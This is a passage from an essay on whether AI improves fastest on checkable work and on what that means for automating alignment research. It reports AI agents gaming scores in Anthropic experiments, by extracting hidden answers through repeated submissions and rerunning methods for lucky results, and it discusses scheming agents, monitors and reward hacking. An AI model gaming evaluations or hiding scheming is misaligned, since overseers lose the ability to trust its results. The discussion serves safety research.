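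People can then correct a draft instead of writing from scratch. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that training on automatically drafted rubrics improved a medical model. It also found that having doctors verify the rubrics made the model's decisions about urgent care more consistent and left fewer vague criteria to exploit. Kruer's ratio is therefore probably too pessimistic for work that people repeat often.

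AI has done less to help people notice what a rubric leaves out. The 84% figure counts criteria that belonged on the list, but a list made up entirely of such criteria can still omit the most important one. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics themselves, and 76% of the weight in those rubrics still rewards a reply for including something. An expert who reviews a draft rubric line by line could approve every criterion without noticing that none penalises a false statement.

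## Whether AI has advanced fastest on the measurable parts of jobs

We might expect AI to have improved most at work that a program can score, because developers can train models most cheaply on it. Many AI researchers take this for granted, but people usually state the claim too loosely to test. Whether a model does well or badly at a task, someone can explain the result by finding a part of the task that a program can or can't score.

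A testable version of the claim is that, among tasks equally hard for people, AI improves sooner and faster at those whose results are easy to check. "Sooner" means that AI reaches a given standard at an earlier date, and "faster" means that its success rate rises more each year. The claim would be wrong if AI had improved just as quickly at drafting contracts as at writing testable programs that take a person equally long. Without matching for difficulty, we might compare processing invoices with planning a merger and attribute the difference in progress to how easily the results can be checked.

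The usual measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. According to Newsroom America, the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. This fits the hypothesis that AI has advanced fastest on the measurable parts of jobs, but doesn't test it, because models can be worse at judgement than at coding while their judgement improves faster.

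### Mathematics

The most impressive evidence for the hypothesis comes from mathematics. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to judge whether the argument holds. Timothy Gowers, a leading British mathematician, recounts in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that by August 2026 OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He had not counted on living to see one of them solved. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that Claude had helped to find of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

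AI has no comparable achievement in law. But law has no list of famous unsolved problems, so it isn't clear what such an achievement would be or how anyone would recognise it. Legal work also differs from mathematics in more than how it is checked, because a client's problem, unlike a theorem, usually isn't specified at the start.

Models are also better at some kinds of mathematics than others. Gowers noticed in August that for nearly all the famous problems AI had solved, it had found a counterexample, a case in which a general claim fails. This would make sense if AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check, since a short calculation can sometimes confirm a counterexample, while a proof may take an expert weeks to read.

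Gowers doubts that the explanation is so simple. Models can also find proofs of difficult statements, and the Riemann hypothesis is now the most famous example. It is also hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this is a counterexample to the claim that, however far you count, there is always another odd number that isn't such a sum, but every mathematician would call it a proof. And if a computer can check both kinds of result in Lean, ease of checking can't by itself explain why models would be better at one than the other.

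### Rating jobs by how trainable they are

Economists have tried to predict which occupations this kind of training will reach. For the index that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built, a language model reads each task along with the job title and first decides whether the task needs a body. About 44% of tasks do, and these score zero. The model rates every other task from 1 to 10, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning, on eight properties:

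- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is visible
- how similar one case is to the next
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quickly and how often feedback arrives
- whether an agent can do the work through software tools
- whether the work leaves a product that someone can inspect

The task's score on the index is

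(average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

so a task with an average rating of 7 scores 67. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more important tasks counting for more. Data entry keyers come out on top with 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Among the broad groups, computing and mathematics has the highest average, at 56.

Verification makes up only an eighth of the score. A task rated 1 for verification and 9 on the other seven measures would average 8 and score 78, higher than data entry, even though nobody could say whether the work was any good. Such tasks are probably rare, because the eight ratings mostly rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 69% of their variation. But that also makes the hypothesis harder to test. If work that is easy to verify is usually also easy to simulate and gives quick feedback, we can't tell which of these properties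 made AI improve at it.

These ratings are also a model's estimates. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used Gemini 3.8 Flash, then repeated the exercise with two other models, whose occupation scores correlated with Gemini's at about 0.97. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of model, but all three could be wrong in the same way about what a payroll clerk does. Agreement was lower when other researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply an older, widely cited rubric for exposure to AI. Those models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels.

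Estimates of which occupations are most exposed to AI depend on the criteria used. Schaal also had models rate tasks, but on how much people differ in skill, how much data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task requires, and how far evolution has prepared the human brain for it. Management ranked among the most exposed occupations, whereas chief executives score low on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, partly because their results are subjective and their surroundings are hard to simulate.

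Neither index measures how much AI has improved. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink start from the view that reinforcement learning drives recent gains and ask where it could go next, so it would be circular to cite their index as evidence that checkable work improves fastest. The index could become evidence if someone recorded how well AI does each task now, measured again in a few years, and compared the gains with the index scores.

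### What workers give to AI

OpenAI has published records of how coding agents perform on its researchers' actual work. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems without human help. The estimate was only 25% for tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

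The serving code should be easier to check than a training run, because a program can confirm that a new version gives the same answers as the old one and measure how fast it runs. Monitoring a training run takes more judgement, since an odd bend in a graph may indicate a fault or mean nothing. These figures therefore count against the simple version of the hypothesis, that AI does best wherever a check exists.

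These results don't refute the claim that, among equally hard tasks, AI has advanced fastest on the measurable ones, because monitoring runs may just be easier than writing serving code. If most runs have no serious problem, an agent that always reports that all is well will usually be right. Serving code has to work with the rest of a large system, under real traffic, on particular chips. A test for it may exist in principle but be too slow or expensive to run each time the agent changes a line, and a test helps with training and daily work only if the agent can use it.

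OpenAI also reported that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the agents' actual improvement may be larger or smaller.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted AI agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every kind of use grew between January and August. Code was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and monitoring grew notably, but high-level planning remained a very small share.

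That share probably understates how much researchers consult AI about planning, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, and an agent may write thousands of tokens to implement a decision that took one sentence to state. Researchers may also prefer to delegate work whose mistakes they would catch, even if the agent is equally good at other work. So a small share of planning isn't direct evidence that models plan badly. However, OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months also needed a person to intervene at least once, so some human judgement may have entered even the delegated tasks.

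Some of AI's earliest effects outside AI companies were on work that has no automatic check. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of online labour markets in which demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. No program can check whether an advertisement is well written. Customers may have accepted worse writing because it was nearly free, so the fall in demand doesn't prove that AI wrote as well as the freelancers. But it does show that AI became good enough for paying customers in a field without automatic checks well before it was solving famous problems in mathematics. This seriously weakens the hypothesis's claim that AI advances sooner on measurable work.

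### Thousands of tasks graded by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger body of evidence on unchecked work. It comes from MIT FutureTech, a group that studies how computing affects the economy. The group collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI responses to over 6,000 kinds of task from American occupations. Raters with experience of the relevant work scored each response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 meant that the response barely met the requirements but was usable without edits.

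Across all 41 models, 60% of responses scored at least 7. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models reached that score about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved about as much on short tasks as on long ones, and with a few exceptions the gains were similar across kinds of job. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to a crashing wave, in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at some group of tasks to nearly always succeeding.

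AI has therefore also improved at work that a program can't check. This is good evidence against the extreme view that only measurable skills improve, but it doesn't show whether measurable skills improve faster. At first sight, AI seems to have improved faster on the tasks that workers graded than on METR's software tasks. The length of task that a model could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months for the worker-graded tasks, compared with every seven months for METR's.

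That comparison is misleading, as Mertens and colleagues recognise. In their data, success hardly depends on task length. Making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%, while in METR's data it would fall to about 34%. With so weak an effect of length, even a small improvement lets a model reach the same success rate on much longer tasks, which makes the doubling time very short.

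We can correct for this by converting both doubling times into *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by b, and length doubles every d months, the log-odds for a task of fixed length rise each year by

b × log₁₀(2) × 12 ÷ d

Mertens and colleagues put b at 0.27 for their tasks and 1.08 for METR's. The last row below uses the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's tasks.

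| Tasks | Doubling time | Yearly gain in log-odds | A 50% success rate after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks graded by workers | 2.7 months | 0.36 | 59% |
| METR's software tasks | 7 months | 0.56 | 64% |
| METR's software tasks | 4 months | 0.98 | 73% |

By this rough calculation, the software tasks improved 1.5 to 3 times as fast, which supports the hypothesis. Both studies measured difficulty by human time, so comparing them is closer to a fair test than most of the evidence. But the studies used different models and covered different periods, and the seven-month figure includes years before RLVR was common. Software also has far more public training data than most office work, so the check may not be the reason for the difference.

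AI doesn't clearly do better in occupations with more checkable work. Computing and mathematics has the most trainable tasks according to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, yet only 55.6% of responses in that group were usable without edits, compared with 63.9% for office and administrative work. The computing tasks took people 20 hours on average, and the office tasks about three. Judging by the small overall effect of task length, this difference would account for roughly five of the eight points between the groups. Law had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, though with only 600 ratings.

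Workers were also grading an easier version of their jobs. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, answers had to be under 700 words, and nobody had to deal with the consequences of a bad one. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentions other research in which AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Freelancers must deliver a complete piece of work to a real customer, and a good 600-word answer may be a small part of that.

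### Progress that no score shows

All of these comparisons need a score, so they are least reliable for work that is hard to score. OpenAI's September report left tasks out of its success rates when its classifier couldn't determine the outcome. This is reasonable, but it excludes the research that is hardest to judge. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of experiments on AI at work used simple, well-defined tasks. Few of these experiments would have detected even an enormous improvement in how well AI advises clients over a long and confusing dispute.

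Even where scores exist, they may not show which kind of work improved faster. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we would need a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. AI capability has no such scale. OpenAI's own figures illustrate the problem:

| Human time for the task | March | October | Gain in points | Growth in successes | Fall in failures |
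|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 times | 30% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 2.7 times | 25% |

The success rate grew by a larger factor on the longer tasks, but more failures disappeared on the shorter ones, so which improved faster depends on the scale we choose. The log-odds in the earlier calculation are another such scale, and no more correct than the others. TasteVal had the same problem, since progress looked much faster in computing time than in final scores. It is easier to tell which tasks reached a given standard first, as long as the standard means the same thing for both. For example, we could ask when experts began to prefer AI contracts to a lawyer's, and when they began to prefer AI code to a programmer's.

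A score that is too coarse can also hide progress. In August 2026 a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to versions of GPT-5, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper, with three attempts each. The paper, *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei), proposed that AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. In the experiment, two debaters argue about which digit appears in a handwritten image, one for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge, which sees only six in total. A correct reproduction needs a trained judge and two debaters that search ahead for good moves.

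Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but models had been improving for about three years by then. The researcher had listed 14 requirements that a correct reproduction must meet, and the number that models met rose steadily from GPT-3.5 onwards. Anyone who looked only at whether the reproduction worked would have missed this progress and concluded that models suddenly learned the task after years of failure.

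GPT-3 lost track of the task almost immediately. GPT-4 did not build a correct judge or a correct debate, and GPT-4 Turbo left empty placeholders for the hardest parts. One of o1's attempts was the first to include a real search and debate. The next models made subtler mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the lying debater help its opponent. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

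If a model meets each of the 14 requirements with probability q, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability q¹⁴, so steady improvement in q can look like a jump in how often the model meets all 14.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 98% | 75% |

Raising a model's success rate on each requirement from 50% to 80% is a large improvement that hardly anyone would notice from the overall verdict, while raising it from 90% to 98% looks like a breakthrough. Real requirements aren't independent, because a model that gets the debate wrong will fail several at once, but the effect is similar.

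The experiment also suggests that whether a task looks trainable depends partly on the model. If every attempt fails completely, they all get the same score, so RLVR has nothing to reinforce. A researcher in 2023 might have called this task unsuited to automatic rewards, although a few years later the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

The reproduction was only one task, with a known right answer, which is why someone could write the 14 requirements. Nobody can write such a list for choosing an important research question. Models may be improving steadily at that too, without yet producing a question that an expert would use. But they would also have produced no such question if they weren't improving at all. The reproduction is therefore a reason to look for partial progress in research judgement, but it isn't evidence that this progress has happened.

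Scores can also exaggerate progress, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro and METR's study of pull requests showed for code. Checkable work has more scores for developers to aim at, which may explain some of its apparent lead.

### Other reasons for uneven progress

Easy checking is only one possible reason why AI is better at some work, and the most obvious alternative is the amount of training data. People have published an enormous amount of prose and code, but much less about how to negotiate a particular merger. This would explain why AI became useful for writing so early, even though writing has no automatic check. It would also partly explain AI's success in software, which has both plentiful data and tests that are easy to run.

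Comparing power plant operators with musicians could help separate the two explanations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate power plant operators high for trainability, because software can simulate a plant and check whether it keeps running. Operators score low on older measures of exposure to language models because they work with little text. Musicians score low for trainability and high on the older measures. AI should improve faster at running simulated plants than at the parts of a musician's job that models can attempt if checks matter most, and more slowly if text matters most. The test would be fair only if developers put similar effort into both.

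Task length is another possible explanation. A judgement about strategy may come after weeks of work, so AI may fail at it because the task is long rather than because it requires judgement. METR's data suggest that length matters a lot for software, while the MIT data suggest that it matters little for short written answers to many kinds of work task. OpenAI could help test this explanation by publishing success rates for monitoring and serving code among tasks of the same length. If the rate for serving code were still much lower, length would not be the main reason.

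Models may also lack information that an employee has. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI should complete with 80% success to records from inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's records indicated and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmarks. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to rely on estimates that convert a general capability score into task lengths. Still, the gap is large, and it appears within AI research itself, where many results can be checked.

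Researchers can easily test whether missing information makes a task difficult by giving a model the task with and without the background an employee would have. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions, GPT-5 did worse. If a full explanation of OpenAI's systems raised success on serving code from 25% to 60%, missing context would explain most of the difficulty, but if success didn't change, the cause would be something else.

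Finally, AI's progress also depends on what developers choose to work on. They use programming themselves, can sell it to many customers, and want agents that speed up AI research. OpenAI's stated goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If developers had also collected thousands of expert judgements of legal strategy and trained on them, AI might now be better at law. This explanation only partly competes with the hypothesis, because one reason to choose mathematics and code is that they are easy to check. To separate the effects of developers' priorities and ease of checking, researchers could compare subjects that are equally easy to check but differ in commercial value, or record how much each developer spends on training for each kind of work.

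A developer could test now whether automatic checks themselves make AI improve faster. It could take one kind of work, such as drafting contract clauses, and write automatic checks for a random half of the clause types. It would then train a model on both halves with the same number of examples and the same amount of computing, using the checks for one half and lawyers' preferences for the other. Lawyers who didn't know which clauses were which could grade the results. If the half with automatic checks didn't improve more, the advantage of checkable work would have to come from developers being able to train on more of it. That extra training probably explains a good part of the advantage.

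## What this means for automating oversight and alignment research

Developers can train AI most heavily on work that a program can check, so how much AI helps with alignment research depends partly on how people judge that research. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many safety researchers want AI to do much of this work because AI already speeds up the development of more capable systems, and people working without AI may not keep up.

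### Scores, experiments and arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research aims to improve a score, for example by making a model flatter its users less often on a standard test. "Normal science" consists of experiments whose results need some interpretation. For instance, when Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to misbehave in other ways, and anyone with a theory about why can test it by training another model. "Conceptual research" can't be tested or proved at the time people have to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. One of Carlsmith's examples is the original 2018 proposal for AI debate.

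An idea can move from conceptual research to normal science, as debate did once language models could argue well enough for researchers to run experiments on it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experiments and worries most about conceptual work, since people have a poor record of settling disputes in fields like philosophy. But most projects involve both. Someone has to choose which experiment to run, and in the TASTE benchmark, safety researchers comparing two proposals for the same question agreed about as often as they would by chance. Someone also has to decide afterwards what the experiments together imply about a new system, which Carlsmith accepts is at least partly conceptual work.

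### How research could mislead without sabotage

Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that this last step could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI is trying to undermine the research.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which a team of AI agents and human researchers studies whether the next, more capable agent is safe. The team produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming and ask whether the assessments could still be wrong.

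The plan needs assessments that show a low risk and are also *calibrated*, meaning that agents rated 99% safe turn out safe 99% of the time. Experience can hardly confirm that assessments are calibrated. If a developer rates 20 successive agents 99% safe when the true figure is 95%, there is still a 36% chance that all 20 turn out safe (0.95²⁰), so a perfect record would be weak evidence that the ratings were right.

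Bowkis and colleagues then argue that the assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where people's errors tend to be in the same direction. One of the two such tasks they emphasise is deciding how much a measurement reveals about the property that matters. Researchers can't safely put an advanced agent in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use proxies. They may test whether the agent answers questions honestly, look for signs of deception inside the network, or train a smaller model to misbehave and study that. If they use a smaller model, they have to judge how relevant it is to a far more capable agent.

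The other task is combining pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone tests it. A safe agent passes every test, and a scheming agent passes each test with a probability of one third. But all the tests rely on one theory of how agents behave, and if the theory is wrong, a scheming agent passes them all. If e is the chance that the theory is wrong, the chance that an agent is scheming after it passes n tests is

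q / (1 + q), where q = e + (1 − e) / 3ⁿ

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the theory is certainly right | Chance of scheming if the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

After ten tests, someone who takes the theory for granted puts the risk at about 1 in 59,000, while someone who allows a 10% chance that the theory is wrong puts it at 1 in 11. The first estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 5,000 even if every test were done competently. Ten more tests of the same kind would barely change the second estimate, but a single study that reduced the doubt about the theory to 1% would lower it to about 1%.

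The weakest part of this step is the claim that human judgement is *systematically* flawed, which Bowkis and colleagues support mostly with history. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. TASTE measured disagreement among researchers, which is a different problem. Asking more researchers helps if their errors are random, but the argument depends on errors that most of them share. Measuring shared errors requires questions with known answers, which TASTE did not have.

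A developer can also protect itself by trusting such evidence less. If it knows that its agents' papers are unreliable, it can give a thousand of them the weight of ten, which makes the research slow instead of misleading. But the right discount depends on how much the papers share the same errors, which the developer doesn't know.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers share errors too, so the argument also depends on automation making the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why it would, and add that reviewers will have far more research to get through.

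One reason is that training rewards research for looking right to a judge, so the errors that survive are the ones the judge misses. This has good experimental support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The weaker model's approval kept rising during training, but the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers, which they had kept out of training. The judge was a model, though, and human judges may miss different errors.

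AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers don't look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see that it is being tested. They also expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of one model share training data and blind spots.

Finally, future alignment research may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. This matters most for research well beyond human ability. Carlsmith aims first for AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. People should find work at that level easier to judge, because human experts already produce it and their colleagues can usually follow it.

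### When the real test is too dangerous

In most fields, researchers don't need to catch every error, because later work exposes the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks this protection. An overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system, which might cause damage before anyone finds the mistake.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company could test a drug on patients, which is informative but could kill them, or on cells in a dish, which is safe but may be misleading. This trade-off is less severe for research on AI capabilities. Even if nobody can tell at first whether an idea for a better training method is good, a good idea eventually improves a benchmark score. A claim that a superintelligent system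 is aligned has no comparable test, because testing it directly means building the system and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe.

The argument is strong for that kind of claim, but much alignment research isn't like that. When a current model flatters its users, developers can see the problem, change the training and look again. The danger is assuming that what worked on these models will work on much more capable ones, which again requires judging how relevant a proxy is. Griffin also grants that there is no common unit for comparing the speed of alignment and capability research. What matters is whether a given system is aligned well enough by the time someone builds it.

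### Reasons for optimism and their limits

Carlsmith, who wrote before Bowkis and colleagues, gives several reasons to expect that people can judge automated research well enough. Physics and biology have made clear progress through experiments, and experts in them often reach consensus, even though they rarely judge work by a single number. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect every part of a model and repeat an experiment as fast as a computer can run it.

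Bowkis and colleagues agree that science corrects itself but attribute this to repeated attempts. Belief in the aether persisted for 18 years after the Michelson-Morley experiment without causing harm. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has corrected itself less reliably. The record of science is therefore a good reason to trust automated experiments on current models, but a weaker reason to trust an assessment that has to be right the first time.

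Companies also have commercial reasons to solve evaluation. A model that cheats on coding tests or tells users what they want to hear is a worse product and is worse at capability research. The work on rubric training shows that companies are already looking for better ways to score uncheckable work. But Carlsmith points out that a company can recover from a failed training run much more easily than from a false assurance of safety. Companies might also train on clear metrics until their models are generally capable, and could be much more dangerous, without ever learning to evaluate work those metrics don't capture.

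Carlsmith suggests that research that is easy to check can help people judge research that is not. If AI could do experiments as well as top human researchers, he would use it to run a huge number of experiments on methods of evaluation. For example, a laboratory could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties can reach those results with the model's help. It could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which methods help readers find them.

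These experiments need someone who knows the right answer, so they can't directly show that a method works when nobody knows it. But Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar experiments, using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. So on this point the two sides mostly differ in how much they expect to learn from the experiments.

### An AI research team on a problem with a score

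Anthropic tried something close to this in 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Here both were small open models, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score was

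performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

where "accuracy with correct labels" is what the strong model achieves when it learns from the right answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the strong model could reach 80%, and the teacher's labels get it to 65%, the score is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97. The copies chose their own experiments, shared results on a forum and cost about $18,000. One of the simpler methods they found, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them.

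The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people can't work more than 336 hours in seven days. The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test. But they beat the researchers' best score by so much that these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

Not all the methods worked outside the setting where they were discovered. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the human result. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were poor there. Wen and colleagues also took one method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's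 production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only that method, with one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed, but so far there is no evidence that the methods help with production models.

Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents were doing "number go up" research. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, and that judging results will then become the bottleneck. That seems right when a score can separate one good idea from a hundred mediocre ones, but without a score, more ideas only give people more to judge.

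In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents problems closer to everyday safety work. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and leaking private information. For each behaviour, they worked against three to five benchmarks, and a method scored nothing if it failed to improve any of them. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

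The best automated methods also outscored proposals from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The comparison is weak, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception, the six human proposals closed an average of 20% of the gap and the automated runs closed 85%, but the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one.

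In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours.

Chen and colleagues say that the worry about flawed human judgement applies less to their study, because it uses a benchmark to judge whether a method works. But someone still has to decide whether a good score on a deception benchmark means that a model won't deceive people when it matters. That decision is one of the two fuzzy tasks in the Institute's argument. Agents also have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

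Both experiments provide some evidence on whether AI errors are hard to catch. Wen and colleagues did not foresee any of the ways their agents cheated, but they found them once they looked. One agent worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In the August study, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent had just rerun an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which human researchers have been known to do. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed whatever the agents would overlook.

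The agents' ideas were often alike, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect. For reducing flattery, 98% of the methods used the same published technique. But shared training isn't the only possible explanation, because the agents also read the same literature survey and could see one another's results. In the earlier experiment, giving each agent a different starting point kept their ideas varied. Agents that use the same technique also don't necessarily make the same mistakes. As for arguments that people can't follow, Wen and colleagues found the agents' ideas much quicker to understand and verify than to invent.

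### Training on easy tasks and hoping it carries over

If people can't score fuzzy tasks reliably, developers could train AI on related tasks that people can score. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer could instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns what makes models honest. But the developer can't tell whether the training worked if nobody can judge the experiments the agent designs.

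Carlsmith suggests a way to test whether a model trained on problems people can judge will also do well on harder ones they can't. Suppose people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

Recent experiments give this limited support. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six datasets into ten difficulty levels, based on the results of thousands of models. Training on one level helped most with neighbouring levels. It helped less with more distant levels, and sometimes left the model worse than it was without training.

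They also found that how difficult people consider a task has little to do with how difficult it is for models. This complicates Carlsmith's ladder, because if people choose the levels by their own sense of difficulty, level 2 may be no harder for a model than level 1.

Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers, and the method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that plain imitation was the only method that didn't carry over from easy problems to hard ones, while reinforcement learning carried over best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, training had almost no benefit or even hurt performance, although training on the forms in two stages helped considerably.

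*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes an image model that learned from simple scenes to follow instructions about how many objects to include and how to arrange them. On more complex scenes, this training closed 79% of the gap with a model that had also trained on complex scenes when measured by individual counts, but only 55% when measured by getting every count in a scene right. A safety assessment also has to get many things right at once, so training on its separate parts may leave a similar gap, though a picture of a few objects is a distant analogy.

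The subject of the easy tasks matters too. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics with a learned reward model scored 34.3 on a conversation benchmark. A model trained with the same reward model on questions from many subjects scored 47.8, and one trained on conversation scored 61.2. Developers should therefore choose practice tasks that resemble the real task as closely as possible.

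All these experiments test whether models can go from tasks that are easy to *do* to harder ones, and the researchers had the answers to both. They don't test what developers need for alignment research, which is for models to go from tasks that are easy to *judge* to hard ones. A difficult theorem can have a proof that a computer checks in seconds, while a simple question about an agent's motives may have no check at all.

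### Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

The other remedy is *scalable oversight*, methods that use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Most of them split a large question into smaller ones that a person can answer. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, the judge may only have to decide the point on which they most clearly disagree.

Debate can help people who start out misinformed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Each question had two possible answers. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy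 didn't improve.

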